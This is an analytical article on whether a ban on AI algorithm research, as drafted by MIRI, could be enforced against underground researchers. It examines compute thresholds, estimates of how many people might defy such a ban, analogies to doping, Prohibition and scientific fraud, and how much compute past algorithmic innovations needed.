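# Whether a ban on AI research could be enforced against underground networks and determined actors

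## What the ban would forbid and why its enforcement is in doubt

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Some researchers think that building one with present methods would probably kill everyone, and they want governments to forbid the attempt. Their proposals usually start with the large data centres where companies train AI models. A few would also ban research into better ways of building AI, however small the computer used.

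Research is harder to police than very large data centres, which investigators can spot by their size and electricity use. A better training method fits into a few pages of text or a file of code, and it is unclear whether governments could suppress such work among people who do not want to stop. The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that has long warned about superintelligence. It has produced two drafts of a ban, and its staff concede much of what doubters say.

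### Why a limit on chips would wear away

AI developers improve their models in three ways. They can use more compute (the computing power that goes into training, testing or running an AI), gather more or better data, or improve the algorithms, the methods by which a model learns from the data. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, each counted as one FLOP. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and by 2025 about 30 models had done so, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its second draft.

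Better algorithms can substitute for chips. Algorithmic progress is an improvement in method that lets an AI reach a given ability with less compute, or a greater ability with the same compute. Suppose regulators judge every model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP to be harmless and forbid anything larger. That judgement applies only to the training methods of the time. If someone then doubles the efficiency of training, the same limit permits models that used to require up to twice as much compute.

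*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the second of the MIRI drafts, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of about three each year. To keep the same limit on what AI can do, inspectors would have to lower the size of the smallest chip cluster they monitor at the same rate, until they were monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could do this and think that nobody should.

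Progress can also come in jumps. The 2017 paper behind today's language models described an algorithm that made it practical to train useful AIs on specialised commercial chips, and another advance of that size could make a compute limit ineffective with little warning. Approaches other than deep learning, which nearly all current systems use, might need far less compute from the start. MIRI therefore wants both chip controls and research restrictions. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, holds that neither would be enough alone.

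### Two drafts of a ban

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would end in human extinction. The draft would set up an international agency with a conference of all member states and a 15-seat council. The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 instead gives control to the United States and China, each with a veto, and expects other countries to follow. The two drafts share much of their wording, and both put the rules on research in Article VIII.

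The treaty covers more research. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models (the most capable models of the day) that would make them more capable or make AI cheaper to develop or use. It defines these methods to include data curation and data generation. It also restricts decentralised training, training methods suited to consumer hardware, research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and improvements in chip design and manufacturing.

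Scher and colleagues keep the restrictions on chips and decentralised training but narrow the others. Their article covers a new training method if it would "significantly" raise general capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the compute required. They permit and encourage work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general capability.

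Those adverbs would be hard to interpret in court. A trick that cuts the cost of a training run by five percent is plainly restricted under the treaty and arguably legal under the November text, although many such tricks together could cause the erosion that worries MIRI. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the ban must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", which is much closer to the treaty's rule than to their own article. The broad version is easier to apply but would make offenders of many more people doing ordinary computer science.

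Both drafts use "restricted research" as an umbrella term. A new Research Controls division would sort it into controlled research, which a state may allow under monitoring, and banned research, which a state must neither conduct nor permit. Article VIII does not say which topics belong in each category. The division could move the boundary as the field changed, and in an emergency the head of the international body could move it immediately for thirty days before needing the council's agreement. A researcher might therefore break the ban by continuing work that was allowed when it began.

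Another clause bars states from assisting, encouraging or sharing banned research. The drafts list funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, supplying controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. Scher and colleagues had in mind operations split across countries, such as a company in one country hiring a person in a second to operate chips in a third by remote connection. Because the clause binds governments, each would have to write it into its own criminal law and set its own penalties, which under the drafts need only be proportionate and strong enough to deter. Applied to individuals, the clause would cover many members of an underground network, meaning a group that secretly exchanges banned results, code or models, including those who did no research and only ran the server or explained a paper to a newcomer.

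The numerical limits are the same in both texts.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report to the international body, which may monitor the run |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

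An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025. Sixteen of them cost roughly $500,000, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running efficiently would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The owner of an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore easily reach the monitored range but would take much longer to reach the prohibited one.

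Scher and colleagues chose the threshold of 16 partly because a lower one would be even less feasible to enforce. They think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests a stricter limit of "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s for an individual. According to a note to the treaty, 16 is double the amount the book treats as clearly safe. Neither number comes from a measurement of danger. The argument on the website is that finding the exact line is not worth the risk, because a limit set too high kills everyone, while one set too low hampers a few people's projects.

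The separate limit on further training exists because many powerful models are already beyond the ban's control. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP in training, and many of these are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using these models, so they propose forbidding only large modifications. The book's website raises the possibility that people could study the inner workings of existing models, learn something about how intelligence works, and use it to devise algorithms efficient enough to avoid detection.

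Together, these limits leave a lot of computing legal. A person may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them, and may train models on them up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. Below those limits, the research ban is nearly the only restriction, and whether it applies depends on what the owner is trying to find out. If one owner trains a program to recognise plant diseases, and another uses the same kind of machine and similar code to test a new general-purpose training method, only the second is breaking the law. Counting chips would not reveal the offence.

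### Where the law stands

No state is known to have banned research on AI algorithms as of December 2026. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had its safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That threshold is ten times MIRI's training limit. The penalties run to 20 years in prison, and individuals with no tie to a company could face them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes no restriction on algorithm research as such. Neither the House nor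 the Senate version has left committee, and Sanders intends to revive the legislation in the new Congress in January, TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports.

A British bill may come closer to restricting methods. ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted it, wants to restrict the "precursors" of superintelligence, and uses that word for techniques as well as equipment in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government will not support the bill.

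The slowdown that some industry leaders have supported is much more limited than a research ban. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attached a similar condition in February. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders collected both remarks in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Such a slowdown would bind a handful of known firms that had agreed to it, while a research ban would have to bind people who never agreed to it.

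### The claim that police could handle the rest

MIRI thinks a research ban could be enforced. *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asserts that a law against publishing improved AI algorithms would be enough to deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations". It argues that local, national and international police and intelligence agencies could then handle the remaining 0.1 percent, who would have far less funding than academic researchers have today.

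The page gives no derivation for the figure and does not specify whether it is a thousandth of all adults or of working AI researchers, a far smaller group. The drafts also forbid more than publication, and someone who would never post a banned algorithm under her own name might still work on it at home. Scher roughly guesses that 1 to 10 percent of present effort would survive criminalisation, but he calls this speculative, and it measures work rather than people.

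Deterrence by punishment prevents an act by threatening a penalty, and the 99.9 percent figure refers to this. It has little effect on a determined actor, meaning a person, group or government that would continue whatever the penalty. Against determined actors the authorities have two other tools. Deterrence by denial makes an attempt look pointless because success is so unlikely, for instance by keeping large clusters out of private hands. Incapacitation removes the ability to act, through custody or the seizure of equipment. The website's plan to leave the last 0.1 percent to the police relies on these two tools, and both require the authorities to know whom to stop or what to withhold. Enforcement therefore depends on how easily the authorities can find the non-compliant minority, those who would continue banned research after the law took effect, as well as on how many there are, and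 fifty people whom nobody can find may be a worse problem than five thousand who post their results online.

*Why a research ban?* acknowledges that a ban could not stop all research. No law can stop a scientist from thinking about algorithms in private, and an underground network for sharing results may form. Some people in the industry already say that humanity should give way to AI, and they might continue their work despite a ban. The paper argues that research would still slow down a lot, and would slow "immensely" if states pursued such networks with the same conviction as they pursue people who try to enrich uranium in a garage.

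The comparison with uranium is better evidence of what governments might be willing to do than of what they could achieve. Enrichment needs scarce material and special equipment. Scher, who works at MIRI himself, considers AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and the research needs relatively few chips. It is also unclear how much a ban would need to slow research. According to the website, the number of breakthroughs separating present AI from systems that can build smarter successors is unknown and could be five or just one. A ban that let through one discovery each decade would gain a great deal of time if five were needed, but might fail within ten years if only one were.

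### Who would break it

The people who might break the ban differ too much for a single answer about enforcement to be very useful. Scher describes three kinds of violator. The first is a government with excellent security and secret data centres that runs a covert programme, perhaps without anyone abroad suspecting it. The second is an established organisation, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is highly skilled and generally obeys the law. The third is rogue academics and researchers with few resources. Scher expects some of them to be ideologically motivated, and he thinks that if they advanced at all, they would do so slowly, through the contributions of many people, or by finding a new paradigm.

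Established organisations are the easiest to deal with, since inspectors know where they are and can be stationed inside them. Covert state projects pit governments and their intelligence services against each other, as in arms control. Rogue academics and poorly funded researchers are the main test of the promise that police could deal with the rest, because they have no declared site to inspect and may own nothing illegal.

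The categories can also merge. A government outside the agreement could decline to prosecute people who break the ban, or a member state could quietly supply them with chips while denying involvement. A few individuals with a rented server would then become a covert project, an organised effort hidden from the authorities that enforce the ban, and no other country's police could reach them. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined intelligence community would notice a large effort with many researchers and chips. They are less confident about small efforts, such as work on an alternative kind of machine intelligence that might take only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

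## How many people would carry on

The number of people who would defy a research ban depends on how many have the skill to do the banned work and what share of them would break the law to do it. If 10,000 people have the skill and one in a thousand would break the law, the police have ten people to find. Estimates of how many people have the skill run from a few hundred to tens of millions, depending on how much skill one thinks the work takes, and MIRI offers no data for its rate of one in a thousand.

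### Counting the people who could do it

In the notes to their agreement, Scher and colleagues estimate the sizes of five populations. The smallest is the group critical to developing frontier models, which they put in the hundreds. Their evidence is a 2025 interview in which David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the enormous compute budget that a frontier model needs. This is one executive's impression of who should control such a budget. An underground researcher would not have that budget, and someone Luan had never heard of might still find a better training method.

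The next figure, about 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies, has firmer support. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors credited on six models, ranging from 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 to 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2. They then nearly doubled the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little for their staff to be counted. Such credits tend to include testers and managers as well as people who improve algorithms. They also leave out academics, and the newest of the six lists dates from August 2025.

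Scher and colleagues give no source for their third figure, 70,000 people at top AI conferences. Some of those people are presumably students or recruiters, and anyone who goes to two conferences in a year may be counted twice.

They offer the last two figures as high-end estimates. Ten hardware companies together employ 896,000 people, but more than half of them work for Samsung or Huawei, which also make phones and many other products, and there may be only a few thousand crucial researchers. The estimate for people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI is in the millions or tens of millions, based on the 8 million users of Hugging Face (a website for sharing AI models and datasets), the 4.8 million students who have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course, and the world's 47 million professional software developers.

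| Group | Estimated size | 0.1 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Fewer than one |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 5 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 70 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | 1 million | 1,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Up to tens of millions | Up to tens of thousands |

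The groups overlap, so adding up the last column would count some people more than once. The hardware row matters less than its size suggests, because a handful of rogue engineers would have great trouble building a chip factory.

People at MIRI disagree about which row to use. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers who matter. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives "hundreds or low thousands". If 0.1 percent of these researchers broke the ban, there would be tens of offenders worldwide under the first estimate and a handful at most under the second.

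The bottom row could become more important over time. The website concedes that nobody can tell how rare the skills will remain as more people enter the field and knowledge becomes public. A ban on teaching would slow the spread of skill, but papers and course videos from before the ban would still be on millions of hard drives. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, and by the end of it many of the people able to break the ban may have been children when it began.

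Applying one rate to every row is also unrealistic. A web developer who once took a machine learning course has almost no reason to risk prison for a better training algorithm. A researcher who has spent fifteen years on the problem and believes it is the most important work in history has far more reason, although the police probably already know who she is. Rates would also differ between countries. If one percent of the world's AI researchers lived where nobody prosecuted this work, and a tenth of them carried on, they alone would make up 0.1 percent of the field.

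### People and effort

Scher guesses that 1 to 10 percent of present effort would survive a ban. This figure measures work rather than people, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.1 percent. He expects effort to fall because people and companies would weigh the chance of getting caught, the work would carry a stigma, and investors would withdraw. He adds that the result depends on how credible the enforcement is.

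Suppose a fraction *p* of researchers carry on and supply a fraction *e* of the field's former effort. On average, each of them contributes *e*/*p* times as much as a researcher did before the ban. If *p* is 0.1 percent and *e* is between 1 and 10 percent, each contributes 10 to 100 times as much. Nobody can work ten times full-time hours, and working in secret without a salary would make long hours even harder, so the two estimates are consistent only under some further assumption.

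The old average may have been low because most people in the field contributed little to the frontier. If the 5,000 company staff did nearly all the frontier work and the other 65,000 conference attendees did almost none, a staff member contributed about 14 times the average. If 70 of those staff carried on, working as hard as before, they would supply 1.4 percent of the old effort, which just reaches the bottom of Scher's range. To reach the top, the 70 would have to come from a core of only 700 people who had previously done all the frontier work.

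Covert state projects could also account for the gap. Scher includes governments among his violators, whereas the website's 99.9 percent figure refers to people and corporations. A government that secretly employed 500 of the 5,000 company researchers would keep a tenth of that workforce active. It could also pay them and supply chips, which no group of hobbyists could do. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* describes such projects as the most likely kind of violation, because a government may see a home-grown superintelligence as a strategic asset.

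Finally, 0.1 percent may be too low. If offenders worked as much as before, 1 to 10 percent of the effort would take 1 to 10 percent of the people, or 50 to 500 of the company staff. But most would have to find another job and do their research in the evenings. If that halved their output, it would take 100 to 1,000 of them.

Scher also leaves open whether effort means hours or money. If it means money, private offenders would find the range much harder to reach, because AI companies spend much of their money on computers that no hobbyist could buy. Matching one percent of that spending would almost certainly require a government or a very rich patron, while one percent of the working hours might take no more than a few dozen stubborn people. How much progress would slow as effort fell is a separate question, since it depends partly on whether the best researchers stop or continue.

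### What researchers would lose besides their freedom

Much of the expected fall in effort would happen even if no one were caught. A frontier researcher today has a high salary, access to a large computing cluster, talented colleagues and an audience for her results. Under a ban, her employer would have to close the project, since a well-known company cannot hide. Conferences would reject her papers and funders would turn her down. She could go on working at home, but she would have to pay for the equipment herself and could tell almost nobody what she found.

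In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the blogger Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a law could slow research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, even if people could physically evade it. He writes that researchers generally want to think "publishable thoughts" and to believe that society regards their work as good or at least neutral. He suggests that if the FBI felt it had a mandate to investigate attempts at AGI, the work might become less attractive even if agents could bring charges only for some loosely related crime. He admits to knowing roughly nothing about policy and offers no measurements, but his argument is plausible because the motives it relies on are easy to observe in ordinary scientific life. Scher and colleagues similarly advise governments to begin with the publication and funding of research, because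 they think most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed.

The argument applies best to people who would probably have obeyed anyway. Someone who thinks that AI ought to replace humanity does not need a university department's approval, and an anonymous online group could give him readers and praise. Benson-Tilsen himself points out that laws against hacking presumably keep many students out of their school's grades database, but "there's tons of piracy". Pirates get the film immediately, and few of their friends think less of them for it. Whether secret AI research would resemble hacking or piracy depends partly on what the researcher's friends think of superintelligence.

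Some evidence suggests that the public would disapprove. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults in October 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), 64 percent wanted efforts to build superhuman AI either banned outright or suspended until someone had proved it safe. But it is easier to disapprove of a company that tries to build a superintelligence than of a relative whose program trains a language model five percent faster. The ban would cover both, and the relative's friends might see him as harmless.

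The standard example of scientists restraining themselves is the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA), and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. The attendees agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain experiments, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or DNA that contained toxin genes. Scher and colleagues cite this as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions voluntarily when they are unsure they can contain a new threat.

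Asilomar offers only limited support for a ban on AI research. The biologists had called for the restraint themselves, and they ruled out only a short list of experiments. Most of the field carried on under safety precautions, so few of them had to give up a career. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* acknowledges that a voluntary ban on AI would require researchers to take the danger seriously, while many circles now celebrate the advances it would forbid. It concludes that legal restrictions are extremely likely to be necessary unless the culture changes soon. That is probably right, and it means the law would mostly have to restrain people who had not asked for a ban.

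A government could also pay researchers to comply. In 1994, several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to employ former Soviet weapons scientists on peaceful projects, so that they would be less likely to sell their skills. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* suggests paying AI researchers to work outside AI or on research with negligible risk. If the relevant group is around 5,000 people, paying each of them a million dollars a year would cost $5 billion a year, which is modest by the industry's standards. A scheme for tens of thousands would cost several times as much and would attract applicants who had never been likely to do banned research. Payments also wouldn't stop a researcher who wants to build superintelligence more than he wants the money, though they might deprive him of collaborators.

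### What AI researchers think of a pause

Recent surveys suggest that many researchers would dislike a ban, but the results vary with the wording and with who answers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that about two-thirds of them were academics and just over half were in North America. It also reports that 70 percent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, though 82 percent thought the public should control any AGI that private companies developed.

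A newer poll found more support for slowing AI development. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. Nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. A quarter preferred the current pace. Opinion may have shifted since the AAAI survey, because researchers had spent weeks reading alarming news about AI. But the poll was small, and it was open to anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI, even one that had not been peer-reviewed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The questions also differed, since slowing the most powerful models is a milder proposal than pausing research, and neither is as strict as making research a crime.

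Researchers also seem to prefer safeguards to prohibitions. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers gave a possible government ban on AI that has experiences of its own an average rating of −0.91 on a scale from −2 to 2. They gave the idea that developers should already be adopting safeguards an average of 0.79. The ban would address a different concern, the welfare of machines, but the pattern is relevant to any law that requires researchers to stop.

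Opposition of this kind often goes together with serious concern. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, collected 1,580 usable answers in December 2024. Half of the respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 10 percent or more, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only a tenth of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks that staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July 2026 more than 1,200 people at those companies signed a statement that asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask for a research ban.

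None of this measures how many people would break the law. The questions were about what governments and companies should do, and people often obey laws they dislike, such as tax laws. If the AAAI's 70 percent applied to the whole field and 0.1 percent of the field carried on, only one opponent in 700 would break the law. If 2 percent carried on, it would be one in 35.

Support for a ban is also a poor guide to how many people would carry on. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, which proposes that researchers pledge a conditional pause, notes that many of them worry about the race but keep working in it. Some presumably think resigning would achieve nothing while everyone else stayed. An enforced ban would weaken that excuse, and a few people who now look committed might stop with relief. If rumours spread that rivals were continuing in secret, the excuse would return,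 even for people who had supported the law.

### How often people break other rules

Behaviour under existing rules is better evidence than opinion. Three studies of doping, alcohol and research fraud all found rates of defiance much higher than 0.1 percent, although none of these offences closely resembles AI research.

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 2,167 athletes at two competitions in 2011. Because athletes have reason to lie about doping, the researchers used a method that protects anyone who admits to it. Each athlete answered either a harmless question or one about doping in the past year, depending on a fact only the athlete knew. The researchers saw only a yes or a no, so a yes incriminated nobody, but they could estimate the group's doping rate because they knew the probabilities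 involved.

Suppose two-thirds of the athletes get the doping question, and half of the rest will answer yes to the harmless one. About 17 percent of all the athletes will then answer yes to the harmless question. If 46 percent of all the athletes answer yes, the other 29 points must come from the two-thirds who got the doping question, and 29 divided by 67 gives a doping rate of about 44 percent.

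Ulrich and colleagues estimated that 43.6 percent of the athletes at the World Championships and 57.1 percent at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the previous year. Blood and urine tests at the same events caught 0.5 and 3.6 percent. Some athletes may have misunderstood the survey instructions or clicked through without reading them, but only a very large error could explain the gap between 43.6 and 0.5 percent.

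Like secret algorithm research, doping is easy to hide. But a doped athlete wins medals and money in public, whereas an underground researcher who announced a breakthrough would be confessing to a crime. An athlete who suspects her rivals of doping also has to dope or lose. If caught, she typically faces a suspension from competition, while the researcher might face years in prison. These differences suggest that the rate of violations would be much lower in AI research. The rate would rise if a company or government bought secret algorithms without asking where they came from, because researchers could then profit without going public.

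The United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. Legal sales figures disappeared, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from deaths due to alcoholism and cirrhosis, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. They concluded that consumption fell at first to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then rose within several years to about 60 or 70 percent of that level.

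Their result is closer in kind to Scher's 1 to 10 percent than to the 0.1 percent, because it measures how much of an activity survived rather than how many people took part. It is also far higher than his range. The comparison is unfavourable to a research ban because millions of people already wanted alcohol, and federal law did not punish them for drinking it. Bootleggers therefore had a huge market, and neighbours had little reason to report them. Few people want to read a new training algorithm, but many would want to use the cheaper or more capable AI it made possible, and they could create a similar market. The recovery after the first years also suggests that a ban's first year is a poor guide to its later effect, because the old suppliers have closed and new ones have yet to organise.

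Scientists are the closest match in background to AI researchers. Fanelli's *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009) combined surveys that asked scientists about their own and their colleagues' conduct. On average, about 2 percent admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. Some offenders will have lied, so the true share is probably higher. When asked about colleagues, about 14 percent said they knew of one who had falsified results. Several people may know of the same case, so the share of scientists who commit fraud could be well below 14 percent.

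Like home research on algorithms, scientific fraud usually leaves little for an outsider to see. But fraud advances a career, whereas banned AI research would end one, and people who commit fraud mostly risk their jobs and reputations rather than prison. Nearly all scientists also condemn fraud. Many AI researchers would consider their banned work valuable and the law a mistake, which could make it easier for them to break the law with a clear conscience.

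The three cases probably exaggerate how many people would break a ban on AI research, because people tend to study offences already known to be common. Nobody surveys the public about enriching uranium at home, the comparison MIRI prefers, and the true rate for that must be close to zero. But a laptop is much easier to get than uranium, so the rate for AI research should fall somewhere between that and the rates in the three cases.

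Fanelli's 2 percent would give 100 offenders among the 5,000 company staff and 1,400 among the 70,000 conference attendees. Those totals are twenty times what MIRI's rate implies, but they would include many people who had broken the rule once. Because the drafts also forbid sharing, a former researcher who sent a banned paper to a friend would count. MIRI's 0.1 percent is very likely too low for offences of that kind. It is more believable as the share who would go on working seriously for years with no salary, no public recognition and a real chance of prison. Investigators would have to pick out those people, perhaps a few dozen, from a much larger group who had only forwarded a paper or run an experiment one weekend.

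## What a small group could achieve with little computing power

Under both MIRI drafts, a few dozen secret researchers could lawfully keep up to 16 unmonitored H100s. With that much compute they could find and test many improvements in training methods, but they could not build a frontier model. A new kind of AI that needed far less compute would remove that limit, and a way to train one large model on many small clusters might also remove it.

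### From an idea to a frontier model

A new training method usually begins as an idea, perhaps that a model would learn faster if its layers passed information along differently. A researcher first tests the idea by training two small models on the same text with the same number of operations, one with the change and one without, and checking which is better at predicting other text. If the changed model does better, she repeats the comparison with larger and larger models to see whether the advantage lasts. A company then uses the method, along with dozens of others, to train a full-sized model.

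A small group could come up with a research idea without any chips and could usually run the first experiment, but larger tests would be harder. One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations (FLOP) a second, though chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. At 40 percent of that speed, sixteen H100s would reach 10^21 FLOP in about two days, 10^22 in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times because they assume close to full speed. MIRI rates most home computers at between a tenth and a third of an H100, so a single home computer would need three to ten months to reach 10^21 FLOP.

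A group with 16 chips that spent two days on each experiment could run about 180 experiments in a year. It could not train a full-sized model, because reaching GPT-4's training compute of 10^25 FLOP would take about 50 years on those chips. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, training a leading model now takes more than 100,000 chips running for months.

The group might try to use somebody else's cluster, but the larger ones would be monitored. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the November draft requires the operator to hand over the code and data beforehand. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods from an approved list, which would not include a newly invented one. Scher expects covert researchers to want these clusters anyway, because they would have few other ways to test their results at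 a larger scale.

### What past discoveries took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, studied how much compute researchers need for a discovery by examining 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He chose these open-weight models because their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, he found the original paper and added up the operations used in its experiments. He also recorded the capacity of the hardware, because some methods need many chips, though only for a few minutes.

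About half of the innovations took less than 10^21 FLOP, and about half required hardware no more powerful than 8 H100s. Nine needed almost no operations, mostly because they are faster ways to do the same calculation, so their inventors could check the result without training a whole model. The table gives five examples from Barnett's list, with the time each would take on 16 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed.

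| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the experiments | Hardware in H100-equivalents | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Architecture of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | Less than 0.1 | Under 2 hours |
| ZeRO (2019) | Saves memory when many chips train one model | Negligible | About 50 | Too few chips |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central calculation | 6 × 10^20 | 2.6 | 27 hours |
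| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Show how to divide compute between model size and data | 10^23 | Not recorded | 6 months |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once | 4 × 10^23 | Not recorded | Nearly 2 years |

The transformer is the most important innovation on the list, and its inventors ran their experiments on a single machine with eight chips of the time. Either draft would let anyone keep a far more powerful machine at home. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of 8 H100s in the world. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

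The limit of 16 chips would mostly block methods that a small group could not use anyway. Barnett has hardware figures for 23 of the innovations, and eight of those took more than 16 H100s. He classifies seven of the eight as techniques for training on many chips at once.

Even so, "about half" is probably too high for future discoveries. The compute used to develop innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. Eight of the 36 date from 2024, and seven of those took at least 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about four months on 16 H100s. If the trend continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. The true share of past innovations that fitted within 8 H100s is also probably below half, because Barnett could not find the hardware capacity used for 13 of them, and ten of those took more than 10^22 FLOP.

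The papers also leave out failed experiments. An inventor may have tried ten unsuccessful ideas before the one she published. These failures matter less for the discoveries that needed the least computing power, since eleven experiments of 10^21 FLOP would take 16 H100s only about three weeks. For a method like multi-token prediction, a similar number of failures would take the same chips two decades.

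However, Barnett measured how much computing power researchers used, and they may have needed much less. A company with thousands of chips has little reason to use them sparingly. He expects that people with few chips would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small machines. A ban might therefore push the remaining researchers toward the low-compute methods that are hardest to control.

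### Methods that need a large model to prove themselves

Barnett counted innovations without measuring how much each one helped, so the half that needed little compute could have contributed very little. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that most of the benefit came from a few methods that work much better in large models. It measures each method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if the method needs a tenth of the compute to match the old one.

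An earlier study estimated that improvements from 2012 to 2023 together produced a 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues looked for this gain in very small models by removing well-known improvements and measuring how much worse the models became. The improvements they tested gave a combined gain of less than 10-fold. Even with other papers' estimates for methods they had not tested, the total stayed below 100-fold.

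Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture, at several sizes. The transformer's gain was a factor of about 8 at one level of performance and 29 at a higher one. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute of a notable model in 2023, and estimated a gain of about 350. A better division of compute between model size and data, the subject of the Chinchilla paper, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, used because gains multiply, these two changes made up 88 percent of the progress the researchers could account for.

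A researcher with a small computer could therefore overlook a very useful method because its benefit looked modest. Some methods might even make a small model worse and a large one better. Small experiments have also contributed to a mistake about how much data to use. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended less data for a given amount of compute than the Chinchilla result later supported, and later work attributed the error partly to the small size of the models they tested. The error did little harm in those models and more in larger ones. By Barnett's figures, the Chinchilla experiments that corrected it took about 10^23 FLOP.

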